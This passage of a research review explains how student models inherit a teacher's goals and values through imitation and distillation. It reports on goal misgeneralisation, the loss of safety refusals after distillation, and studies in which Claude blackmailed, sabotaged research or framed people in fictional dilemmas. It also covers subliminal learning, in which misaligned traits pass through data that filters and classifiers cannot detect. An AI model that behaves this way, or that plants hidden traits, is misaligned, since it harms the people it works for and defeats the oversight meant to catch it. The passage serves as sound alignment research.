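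While Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the teacher's whole policy and lacks only the reward behind it, a real student has seen only part of the policy and has to extrapolate the rest. Suppose the apples were always in the left-hand bowl. The recordings then fit "take the apple" and "take the fruit on the left" equally well. If somebody swaps the bowls, the student has to do one or the other, and its training will have left it with a tendency towards one of them even if it has no explicit theory of what the teacher wanted.

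The teacher's aims also matter when the student's abilities differ from the teacher's. Christiano's robot can't stack blocks as fast as a person, so it needs to know that the person cares more about the pile than the speed. A student that plans better than its teacher could improve on the teacher's choices, but it would have to know which of them were mistakes.

### The expert and the anti-expert

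Shah and colleagues report an experiment in which an agent learned to follow an expert, and then met a partner that it should not have followed. The agent came from an earlier DeepMind project, which *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes. It moves around a simulated three-dimensional world with obstacles and coloured spheres. Its task is to visit the spheres in a particular circular order, which changes at random in each episode. Nobody tells it the order. It scores:

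- +1 for the first sphere it enters, and for each correct sphere after that
- −1 for each incorrect sphere
- 0 for going straight back into the sphere it has just left

The circuit counts in either direction. With five spheres, an order picked at random has a 1 in 12 chance of being correct.

For much of its training, the agent shared the world with an expert that visited the spheres in the correct order. The expert sometimes vanished partway through, so the agent had to remember the route. The agent learned by reinforcement learning and earned rewards only for its own visits to the spheres, not for following the expert, although a separate part of the training made it predict where the expert was. It also received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to tell when it was going wrong.

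The agent learned to follow the expert and to continue the circuit alone after the expert left. In 1,000 trials, every circuit it completed went in the direction the expert had shown, although the other direction would have earned just as much.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which always goes to a wrong sphere next. They tested each type of partner 100 times in worlds with five spheres, and the partner no longer vanished.

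| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent with the expert | About as good as the expert |
| Agent with the anti-expert | Negative, and far worse than a random policy |
| Standing still or moving at random | Usually 0 or 1 |

The agent kept following the anti-expert and losing points. Under the scoring rules, an agent that followed it exactly through 20 spheres would finish with −18 points. The agent could have worked out the right order from the penalties. Five spheres form ten pairs, and the correct circuit uses five of them. If the agent followed the anti-expert through one full circuit, it would lose a point on each of the other five pairs, and could infer that the remaining pairs make up the correct circuit.

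The agent had learned to follow its partner rather than to visit the spheres in the right order. It could still find its way around obstacles, so it hadn't lost its skill. When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. That failure does much less harm to its score, because an agent that does nothing loses no points. Shah and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases like the anti-expert, in which a system keeps the abilities it needs for the intended task but uses them for a different goal that fitted its training. They don't claim that the system represents this goal internally.

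The original researchers had seen the same behaviour. The agent kept following the expert even when the expert began to make mistakes halfway through an episode. When the expert showed a wrong route and vanished, the agent repeated it alone. The researchers also found an artificial neuron that became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether it had gained or lost a point there. The agent's behaviour suggests that its rewards had little influence on where it went next, though one neuron can't show that the network ignored them.

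The training conditions help explain this. In a small, flat world with four spheres, an agent first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route, and finally to try visiting the spheres in different orders until it found the right one. By then it hardly needed the expert. Shah and colleagues' agent never reached this last stage, because its designers kept making the world harder so that the expert would stay useful. An agent that tested different orders would probably have coped better with the anti-expert.

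This agent learned to imitate by earning rewards, not by behaviour cloning, but it shows how a good record can mislead. Anyone who had watched only its training would have concluded that its goal was to visit the spheres in the right order, and a student cloned from recordings of that training could have picked up either goal. The agent also had no way of judging a teacher before copying it, so it did well only as long as somebody else chose good partners for it.

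### Other examples, and how common they are

The same failure can occur when a language model continues a pattern of examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample conversations in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" Its instructions were to answer once it knew all the values, but in every example the computer asked a question first.

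In the best-known case, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to play a video game that rewarded it for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Shah and his colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible, so it probably hadn't been looking for the coin.

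*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is a case study of goal misgeneralisation in which the competing goals concern an object's colour and its shape. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still treats goal misgeneralisation as one of two general ways that training on rewards could produce a misaligned agent. The other is a reward that fails to capture what people want.

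We can't estimate from these examples how often the failure happens, because researchers designed many of them to produce it. The sphere-following agent is more worrying because it came from a project with a different purpose.

More varied training can prevent the failure. Agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. The sphere agent's designers similarly suggested training it with a wider range of partners. The system could also keep track of every goal that fits its training and ask a person when those goals would lead to different actions, much as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's student does. With the anti-expert, "follow the partner" and "avoid penalties" would start to conflict after the first few wrong spheres. But a system that asked for help whenever its candidate goals conflicted might ask too often to be useful.

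Developers also can't vary a feature of the world they haven't thought of. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. Once the pandemic starts, she wants video calls, but the assistant may keep booking tables and try to talk her into going.

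## What happens to a teacher's visible values when its student is trained

Some of a teacher's values show in its conduct. A language model may refuse to help with a crime, avoid stereotypes, admit ignorance or keep a stranger's address private, and an evaluator can count how often its student does the same. These counts cover only the situations in the test, so they measure the student's values only partly. Developers often skip such tests. According to *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), evaluations of distilled models focus on skill and don't check whether traits such as safety also transferred.

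### Distilled reasoning models

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with *instruction-tuned* models, which are trained to follow instructions and behave as assistants. The models had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. One group of the reasoning models had learned by distillation. It included a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

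| Test | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score under neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers under neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Stereotyped answers under instructions that encourage bias in general | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Refusals to say whether an act is wrong | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Refusals to answer questions about events after training ended | 24.5% | 8.2% |
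| Personal data revealed after examples of protecting it | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Personal data revealed after examples of disclosing it | 96.5% | 49.7% |

The distilled models were more biased, about as toxic, and much better at keeping personal data private. They were less honest about the limits of their knowledge, since they usually answered questions about events they couldn't know of. The biggest change was in safety. On prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, the instruction-tuned models resisted about 80% of the time and the distilled models about 20%, even though the distilled models refused a third of harmless moral questions.

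The paper's summary chart shows every kind of trustworthiness getting worse, but the figures come from different groups of models. The privacy figure, for example, comes from models that other developers trained on written reasoning, and those models leaked far more private information than the distilled ones.

These comparisons don't show that the teacher passed anything on. DeepSeek built most of R1's students from base models, not instruction-tuned ones, so a student that fails to refuse may never have learned to refuse. To trace a bias to R1, researchers would need to find the same bias in R1 and a different one in students of another teacher.

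Kini and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from drift, meaning how far training moves a model from its instruction-tuned counterpart, which they measure by KL divergence. The measure doesn't predict harm very well. On the toxicity prompts, the small distilled Qwen model drifted by 357 and a model trained with rewards by 346, yet the average toxicity score was 20% for the distilled group and 31% for the reward-trained group. Drift also tends to be larger for any model that reasons at length, because small differences add up over more tokens.

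### Why restraint can go missing

A transcript of a solved maths problem shows the skill the student is supposed to learn, but it contains no refusal because nobody asked for anything harmful. A scrupulous teacher and an unscrupulous one could have written the same transcript, so copying it can't teach the student either teacher's values unless the text carries a hidden trace of the teacher's traits, as in subliminal learning.

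Adding a few harmful requests to the training data may not help much. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the teacher refuses such requests 99% of the time while the student refuses them half the time. The forward KL divergence between these refusal rates is about 0.64 on a harmful request. Averaged over all requests, it is only 0.00006, and training can reduce the loss much more by improving the student's algebra.

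A student that already knows how to refuse can also lose the habit. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, took small instruction-tuned models and trained each to match a larger model of the same family on about 15,000 harmless instructions. They did this once with a *chat template*, the set of markers that separate a user's words from the model's, and once with plain text. They then tested all the students with the template, as people would normally use them. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, on whichever test changed most for that student:

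| Student | Test | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

None of the training data was harmful. A likely explanation is that the template marks the setting in which the model has learned to refuse, and thousands of training examples in that setting show it complying every time. Training on plain text has little effect on the model's behavior in that setting, but students trained this way also improved less at following instructions than those trained with the template.

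Training on the data without a teacher caused much of the loss of safety. After training with the template on the reference answers alone, Gemma complied with 53.2% of the SORRY-Bench requests, slightly more than after distillation. Qwen's result was similar. But distillation made Llama considerably less safe than training on the reference answers did.

Budathoki and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the student's template rather than the teacher's, but their figures don't fit this very well. When only the Gemma student saw the template, 18.3% of the SORRY-Bench requests succeeded, and when only its teacher did, 16.9% succeeded. The large loss appeared only when both saw it. Llama did better on HarmBench with either mismatch than when teacher and student both used plain text. It isn't clear why a mismatch should protect a student, so a developer shouldn't rely on it yet.

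### Students that keep their old habits

The obvious remedy is to have the teacher deliberately demonstrate restraint. In *deliberative alignment*, a reasoning model receives a harmful or harmless request and a written safety policy, and reasons about the policy before answering. The developer discards the bad answers, removes the policy from the prompts, and trains the student on the remaining examples. The student should then learn to reason about safety without being shown the policy.

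Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested this with seven teachers and six students in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. The larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests, but their students weren't reliably safer. Some strong teachers were worse than weaker ones at making a particular student safe. Weak teachers did predictably reduce their students' skill. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student lost about half of its score on general tests after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

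The students' failures were also inconsistent. When a student gave a harmful answer, the researchers sampled eight answers to the same request, and in a significant fraction of these cases more than half were safe. The harmful answers tended to be those on which the student's word probabilities and internal activity were still closest to those of the model before training.

Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose among the eight answers, picking the one whose internal activity least resembled the original model's. Harmful requests succeeded 28% to 35% less often, depending on the test, though scores on general tests fell by about 8% and 11%. The method still worked after further training with rewards. Because choosing answers this way made the students safer, the link to the original model is probably not a coincidence. The student seems to have learned the teacher's restraint without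 losing its own earlier habits, which would help explain why a better teacher doesn't guarantee a safer student.

### Models distilled without permission

In its February 2026 post about the Chinese companies that copied Claude, Anthropic wrote that "illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards". A few lines later it wrote, more cautiously, that such models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". It gave no measurements to support either claim.

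Part of the claim is plausible, because the student probably wouldn't learn much of Claude's restraint from these transcripts. The companies mainly wanted technical skills, and Anthropic's example of a typical prompt asks for careful data analysis, which Claude would have no reason to refuse. A company could also delete any refusals it collected.

The finished model may still have restraint, because its developer can add safety training of its own. Whether it does so has little to do with where the programming transcripts came from. A developer can even have Claude write training text that teaches the developer's chosen values instead of Claude's. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

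The experiments with other teachers give the claim some indirect support. Distilled reasoning models did badly on Kini and colleagues' safety test, and Budathoki and colleagues found that refusals weakened after training on harmless data. Neither effect depends on whether the teacher's owner gave permission, so the same risk applies to authorised distillation, including a company's distillation of its own models.

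As with skill, researchers can't tell from testing a finished model how much of its behavior comes from Claude's transcripts and how much from the rest of its training. They would have to train one version of the model with the transcripts and one without, give both the same safety training, and compare how often each refuses.

### A separate teacher for values

Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters from the company Reflection, learned from one teacher for skill and another for conduct. Both teachers began as copies of the same partly trained network. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, the alignment teacher learned an order of priorities:

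- safety and its identity as an AI assistant, which no instruction may override
- accuracy and following instructions
- general helpfulness, as a default

The alignment teacher's safety transcripts came from a version of deliberative alignment. A second model rewrote the reasoning to read like someone thinking about safety rather than reciting a policy. These made up only 1.6% of the teacher's supervised data. Reinforcement learning followed, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one and a judge that penalised both harmful help and needless refusals.

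Reflection taught honesty about ignorance in a different way. A correct answer to a factual question earned 1 point, admitting ignorance earned half a point, and a wrong answer earned nothing, so answering gave a higher expected score only if the model was more than 50% likely to be right. The first examples came from an earlier version of Beam, because another model would have known different facts and admitted ignorance in the wrong places. This avoids the imitation gap that makes a student bluff. Before the reinforcement learning, when the model reasoned for longer, it gave wrong answers to 41% of the questions it had declined after brief reasoning. Afterwards, the figure was 12%.

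Reflection then merged the two teachers by on-policy distillation. The alignment teacher scored all the student's responses about safety, identity and the limits of its knowledge. The two teachers shared the scoring on tasks such as following complex instructions.

The student retained the alignment teacher's honesty about ignorance. On a factual test that penalises wrong answers, the student scored 11.3, the alignment teacher 10.7 and the reasoning teacher 0.2. The student also scored within half a point of the reasoning teacher on AIME 2026.

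The student copied the teacher's refusals less exactly. During reinforcement learning, the alignment teacher's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% and its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. During the merge, refusals fell by 4.4% and compliance with harmless requests rose by 9.9%. So the student lost about half of the teacher's gain in refusals but recovered most of the helpfulness the teacher had lost. Reflection saw this pattern repeatedly in earlier versions of Beam. In Reflection's own conversational tests, the released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

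Many users would prefer the student's balance to the teacher's. But a developer who had carefully checked the alignment teacher would still have to check the student, because the student behaves differently.

A student with two teachers might also behave like one or the other depending on what a request looks like, which Reflection calls "split-braining". Its researchers tested for this by putting hard reasoning problems inside ordinary conversations. The models reasoned about as well as usual, but they sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved as the alignment teacher would. This failure is mild, but it would be serious if a model also became less careful about harm whenever a task looked like programming. The formatting result gives some reason to test for that.

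A teacher can also be useful without having good judgement. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses a safety teacher that refuses nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless instructions, yet its students became safer without refusing harmless requests too often. This suggests that developers can pass on part of a teacher's conduct by controlling where the teacher supervises the student. The students ended up with better judgement than their teacher because the developers supplied that judgement when they designed the training.

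### Examples of good conduct and the reasons for it

A student that copies good conduct only in familiar situations might do better with an explanation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, and it did something of this kind 22% of the time.

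The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which it behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts by giving Claude extra instructions that encouraged it to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. In these transcripts the model behaved the same way but also explained its behaviour, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

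The most efficient data, transcripts in which Claude gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical problem, looked quite different from the tests. Three million tokens of it worked as well as about 85 million tokens of explained dilemmas, which had reduced the rate to about 1%. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. This result matters more than the score on the dilemmas, because training on near-copies of a test can improve the score without improving much else.

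It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the reasons themselves. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice or both.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a toy experiment that varies fewer things at once. Researchers trained a model on maths solutions with the final answer in a box. The model learned this as a habit for maths and mostly left out the box when answering questions about gifts or technical problems. A model whose training also included the sentence "I put my final answer in a box" was much more likely to use boxes everywhere.

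This may be because the model, once it has written that sentence, tends to continue in a way that fits. Inserting the sentence into the model's answer also made a box more likely. Reasons could work the same way in ethics, so that a model that states a principle would act on it partly to stay consistent. This would still be useful, but it might fail when the model doesn't state the principle.

The same demonstrations can teach two students different values, depending on what the students read beforehand. In a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, two models read different documents about why an AI prefers certain cheeses. One set of documents based the preference on affordability and the other on support for American products. Both models then trained on identical examples of cheese preferences. Afterwards, each model applied the value from its own documents to new subjects.

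This kind of teaching may be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave models a fictional job choosing ships for trading voyages. Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In later tests where the two motives conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents, and made the profit-maximising choice 92% of the time if it had trained on the profit documents.

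The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with choices that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model, which had read 190 million tokens of documents about its values, now followed the charter only 13% of the time. The profit model chose profit 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter model still endorsed the charter about as much as before, so an evaluator who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

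The result is less surprising than the figure of 2% makes it sound, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives and every example that distinguished them favoured the opposite motive. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who trains a student on a teacher's transcripts. If nearly all the transcripts fit several motives, a few careless ones could strongly influence which motive the student learns.

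Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules that it had only read about. The examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. A model that had read the whole charter followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for one that had read unrelated text. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank further when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them.

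These findings are compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results. In their best data, each transcript contained both the conduct and the reasons for it, and they too concluded that combining the two works best. Baines and colleagues mostly kept them apart, and used an invented job instead of real ethical questions. On present evidence, a model trained on examples alone generalises poorly, and training it on reasons alone has a weak effect on what it does.

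### The AI characters a model has read about

A student has also read about how AIs behave before its training begins. Kutasov and colleagues think this explains much of Claude's misconduct in the fictional dilemmas. Nearly all of its safety training had used conversations without tools, so in a dilemma where it could act on its own, the model may have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. In one scenario, it behaved much worse when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good conduct depended on that name.

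They then trained base models on invented stories about AIs that act in line with Anthropic's constitution. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misconduct, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other test situations. A larger collection, which also included documents about the constitution, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

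Tice and colleagues had found a similar effect when they varied the text about AI in small models' pretraining data. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that the portrayal of AI in training text affects a model's behaviour. They are weaker evidence about values, because most of the tests are short stories about an AI facing a temptation. A model trained on text about honourable AIs may only have learned to end such stories differently.

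The effect matters for imitation because a teacher's transcripts never cover every situation. In situations they don't cover, a student may fall back on what it learned earlier, as Pathmanathan and Huang's students seemed to do when they gave harmful answers. Two students could therefore copy the same teacher equally well but respond differently to an unfamiliar temptation, because their base models were trained on different text about machines.

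## Traits passed on through data that does not mention them

A student model can pick up a trait from text even when no reader can find the trait there. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on lists of numbers written by a model that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. They called this effect subliminal learning. Their preprint, *Subliminal Learning*, appeared in July 2025, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. If the effect is general, a developer can't learn from reading the training data what a student will inherit.

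### Owls in the numbers

The main experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers take a model, such as GPT-4.1, and give it a trait, either with an instruction to love owls or by further training. This makes the teacher.
2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences, such as 285, 574, 384.
3. A filter throws away every answer that breaks a strict format, so no words get through.
4. A fresh copy of the original model trains on the remaining answers. It never sees the instruction about owls.
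5. The researchers ask this student many questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed 23% to 38% of the answers and that each student then trained on 10,000 of the rest. The students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). This comparison rules out the possibility that training on numbers makes any model favour owls.

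Cloud and his colleagues then used misaligned teachers, and they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students of these teachers still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. Traits also passed through more realistic data, including computer code and written reasoning on maths problems. In the maths experiment, the teacher had learned to write insecure code, and the researchers kept only transcripts with correct answers and harmless reasoning. Students that learned from these transcripts became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

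To check whether the filters had missed something, the researchers read many examples themselves and found no sign of the traits. Language models asked to classify the data couldn't reliably detect the traits either.

Most other models can't learn the trait from the numbers, which is the best evidence that the numbers have no hidden meaning. If they meant "owl" in a general code, a different model should have been able to learn it. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but had no such effect on one based on Qwen2.5. Transfer also failed between most pairs of GPT models, but worked between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably started from the same partly trained network. The *Nature* version states the condition for transfer a little more loosely, as base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

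This condition makes the effect unlikely in some of the cases people worry about most. R1 had a different base model from its Qwen and Llama students, and Claude presumably has a different one from the Chinese models that trained on its output. But developers who merge several specialists into one student often start all of them from the same base model, and the effect is strongest in that case.

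### Why one step of copying moves a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the result. In a simple version, teacher and student both start from weights θ, and the teacher's weights are θ + Δ after it has acquired the trait. The student then learns to copy the teacher's outputs on inputs the developer picks. If Δ is small, those outputs differ from the student's before training by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes.

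The student reduces half the squared difference between the two sets of outputs. At the start, the gradient of this loss is −JᵀJΔ. Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction with a step size η, so the student's weights change by:

ηJᵀJΔ

The inner product of this change with Δ shows whether the student has moved towards the teacher:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. The result holds for numbers, code or any other inputs, because the inputs enter only through J. The product is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect, to this order, on the outputs the student copies.

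An invented model with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Its answer to a number question is a + b, its liking for owls is b, and both weights start at 0. The teacher is a copy with b raised to 1, so its number answer is 1. The student is another copy, trained to match that answer. With η = 0.1, the student's first step raises both of its weights by 0.1, because the number answer doesn't show which weight was changed in the teacher. The student's liking for owls is now 0.1, although its training included no questions about owls.

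The theorem covers one small training step. If the student in the example keeps training until its number answers match the teacher's, it ends with both weights at 0.5 and half the teacher's liking for owls. In a real network, J changes as the weights change, so later steps could undo the first step's effect.

The shared starting point is also essential. Suppose another student starts with a = 2 and b = 0. Its number answer is 2, which is too high, so training lowers both weights until the answer matches the same teacher's exactly. This leaves the student with an owl score of −0.5, which represents a dislike of owls.

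Even with a shared start, a student can move towards its teacher overall without gaining a particular trait. If the teacher had raised both weights by 1, and the number answer were 2a − b, the first step would raise a by 0.2 and lower b by 0.1. The student would be closer to its teacher, but its preference for owls would weaken. This can't happen if Δ is one small step of training towards owls, but a real teacher's weights result from many training steps with different purposes.

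The theorem also doesn't directly cover the most common experiment, in which the teacher is only instructed to love owls. The teacher still has its original weights, so Δ is zero. Explaining this case requires showing how an instruction can act like a change in the weights.

Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The student learned to classify digits without seeing pictures of them or copying any of the teacher's outputs for the ten digits. This goes further than Hinton's result with the missing threes, because that student had trained on real digits.

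### What carries the trait

Researchers have proposed three main mechanisms for language models. Amir Zur and his colleagues suggested *token entanglement*, in which raising the probability of a certain number also raises the probability of a certain animal's name, because the model's output layer happens to link them. A student that learns to write the number more often would also say "owl" more often.

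Simon Schrodi and his colleagues found that the trait still passed when they trained students only on tokens without this tie. They traced the effect to *divergence tokens*, the few places where teachers with different favourites would write different numbers. For example, an owl-loving teacher might continue a sequence with 574 where a cat-loving one would write 571. When they excluded these tokens from training, the effect disappeared.

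Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, set out to explain what changes inside the student. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. Blank and her colleagues measured the average difference that the instruction "You love cats" makes to the teacher's activity. They then used this difference as a steering vector in several tests:

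- A teacher with the vector and no instruction still produced numbers that passed on the preference.
- A teacher with the instruction, but with the vector removed, produced numbers that passed on almost none of it.
- Training gave the student a vector of its own that pointed in nearly the same direction.
- Undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of its new preference.

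This account fills the gap in the theorem, since an instruction that acts like a constant added to the model's activity is close to a small change in its weights. It also predicts which traits will pass to students. Of the vectors for 16 animals, four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had no effect on the original model's preferences, and students didn't acquire a preference for those animals either. The account also explains why traits fail to pass between different models, because each network represents cats along a different direction. A vector from OLMo, another open model, made it worse at predicting cat-biased numbers from Qwen.

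The steering-vector and divergence-token explanations are compatible, since one describes what the student learns and the other where in the data it learns it. Token entanglement looks less important. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that it contributes in the number experiment but isn't the main cause. Part of the disagreement may come from loose use of the word "entanglement". *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of link between an animal and a number, ranging from a correlation in the output to an internal state that controls the answer. It notes that evidence for one kind doesn't establish the others.

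Blank and her colleagues don't claim a complete explanation. Adding the student's vector to the original model doesn't fully reproduce the preference for cats, and removing the vector from the student doesn't fully eliminate it.

### When the effect disappears

The most serious challenge to the practical importance of all this comes from Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a cheap way to train a large model. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ alone and learns a small addition:

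W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow matrices, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the addition can use. The constant α scales the addition. Most experiments on subliminal learning in open models use LoRA.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect rises and then falls as the rank r increases. A Qwen student expressed a preference for wolves in 21% of its answers at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256, compared with 9% before training. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead. Blank and her colleagues also found no effect from training all the weights in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models.

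The effect also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Training had used Qwen's default prompt, which tells the model that it is Qwen. At rank 32, the student's preference for wolves dropped from 50% to 13% when the researchers left that prompt out. Applying the learned weights only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. So the student had learned something closer to a preference for wolves when told it is Qwen than to a general preference for wolves.

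The evidence conflicts on several further points:

- Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, while Blank and her colleagues did when they combined LoRA with an adaptive optimizer, which scales the step for each weight separately.
- Blank and her colleagues found that ordinary gradient descent doesn't pass on preferences in language models. Another group reported that it can with the right settings, but Blank's group couldn't reproduce this.
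- Cloud and his colleagues found that the small digit classifier learned with any optimizer, even from a single ordinary step.
- Their strongest results came from GPT models that they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that training works.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, offer a way to reconcile some of these findings. They could recover the teacher's trait from datasets that had no effect on the student, so the data contained information about the trait that the student had failed to learn. When they added meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the table that turns tokens into numbers, students that had seemed unaffected picked up the trait. If that is right, "artifact" is too strong a word. Finding no effect under one training method gives little assurance that another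 method will have none, although nobody has yet shown a strong effect from full training of a large language model.

The requirement for a shared base model may also be less strict than it first seemed. Hu and colleagues mention later work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions instead of continuing number sequences. Such answers can carry more signals that any model can interpret, so this transfer may be a subtler form of ordinary imitation.

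### Teachers that only give scores

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that on-policy distillation isn't safer than training on the teacher's text, even though the student trains on text it wrote itself. They made teachers by training well-behaved models on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as harmful medical advice, which made the models broadly misaligned. Students started from the same well-behaved models and learned from these teachers on harmless prompts in three ways: by copying the teacher's text, by matching its full probabilities on that text, and by on-policy distillation, in which the teacher only scored the words the student had chosen.

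The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama student gave coherent but misaligned answers, averaged over four teachers. The teachers gave such answers 83.3% of the time, and the original model 6.7% of the time.

| Training method | Ordinary requests | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching its full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

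For the first two methods, a filter removed any misaligned text from the ordinary requests. In a separate test of on-policy distillation, the researchers removed the student's misaligned answers before each update. They kept 80% to 85% of the answers, and the student became just as misaligned. Training therefore wasn't simply rewarding the bad answers that the student occasionally wrote.

The results for ordinary requests are easier to explain than the owl result. Many of the prompts asked for advice, and a teacher that favours bad advice will give slightly higher scores to careless wording even in an acceptable answer, so its scores reflect its values fairly directly. The maths results are more surprising, because a solution to an equation leaves little room for a harmful opinion. Students that learned from the teacher on maths were still about four times as likely as the original model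 to give misaligned answers, although the effect was much weaker than for ordinary requests and the researchers used over six times as many examples.

Askin and colleagues also separated the teacher from the text. They had one misaligned teacher supervise a student on answers that another misaligned model had written:

| Teacher | Writer of the text | Student's misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 52.8% |
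| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 51.7% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 12.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 16.4% |

Changing the teacher had a large effect, while changing the writer had little. The researchers conclude that the teacher determines which bad behaviour is passed on and the data control how much. A developer who checks only the text would therefore miss the more important factor, the teacher.

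All three methods also worked in the other direction, bringing misaligned students almost back to the original model's level of alignment when they learned from an aligned teacher. This is encouraging, but the students had been through extensive safety training before the researchers made them misaligned, so the teacher may only have revived the effects of that training. No student in these experiments acquired good conduct for the first time. The models were also trained with LoRA, so Nief's objection applies here as well.

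A teacher can influence a student with even less information. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of invented words or decimal numbers, and a judge gave each list a single score. The judge was the student's own base model with a preference for a particular animal. Training used the group-based reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1, so the student learned only from its own lists and their scores. To isolate the effect of the animal, they compared each student with one whose judge preferred a different animal.

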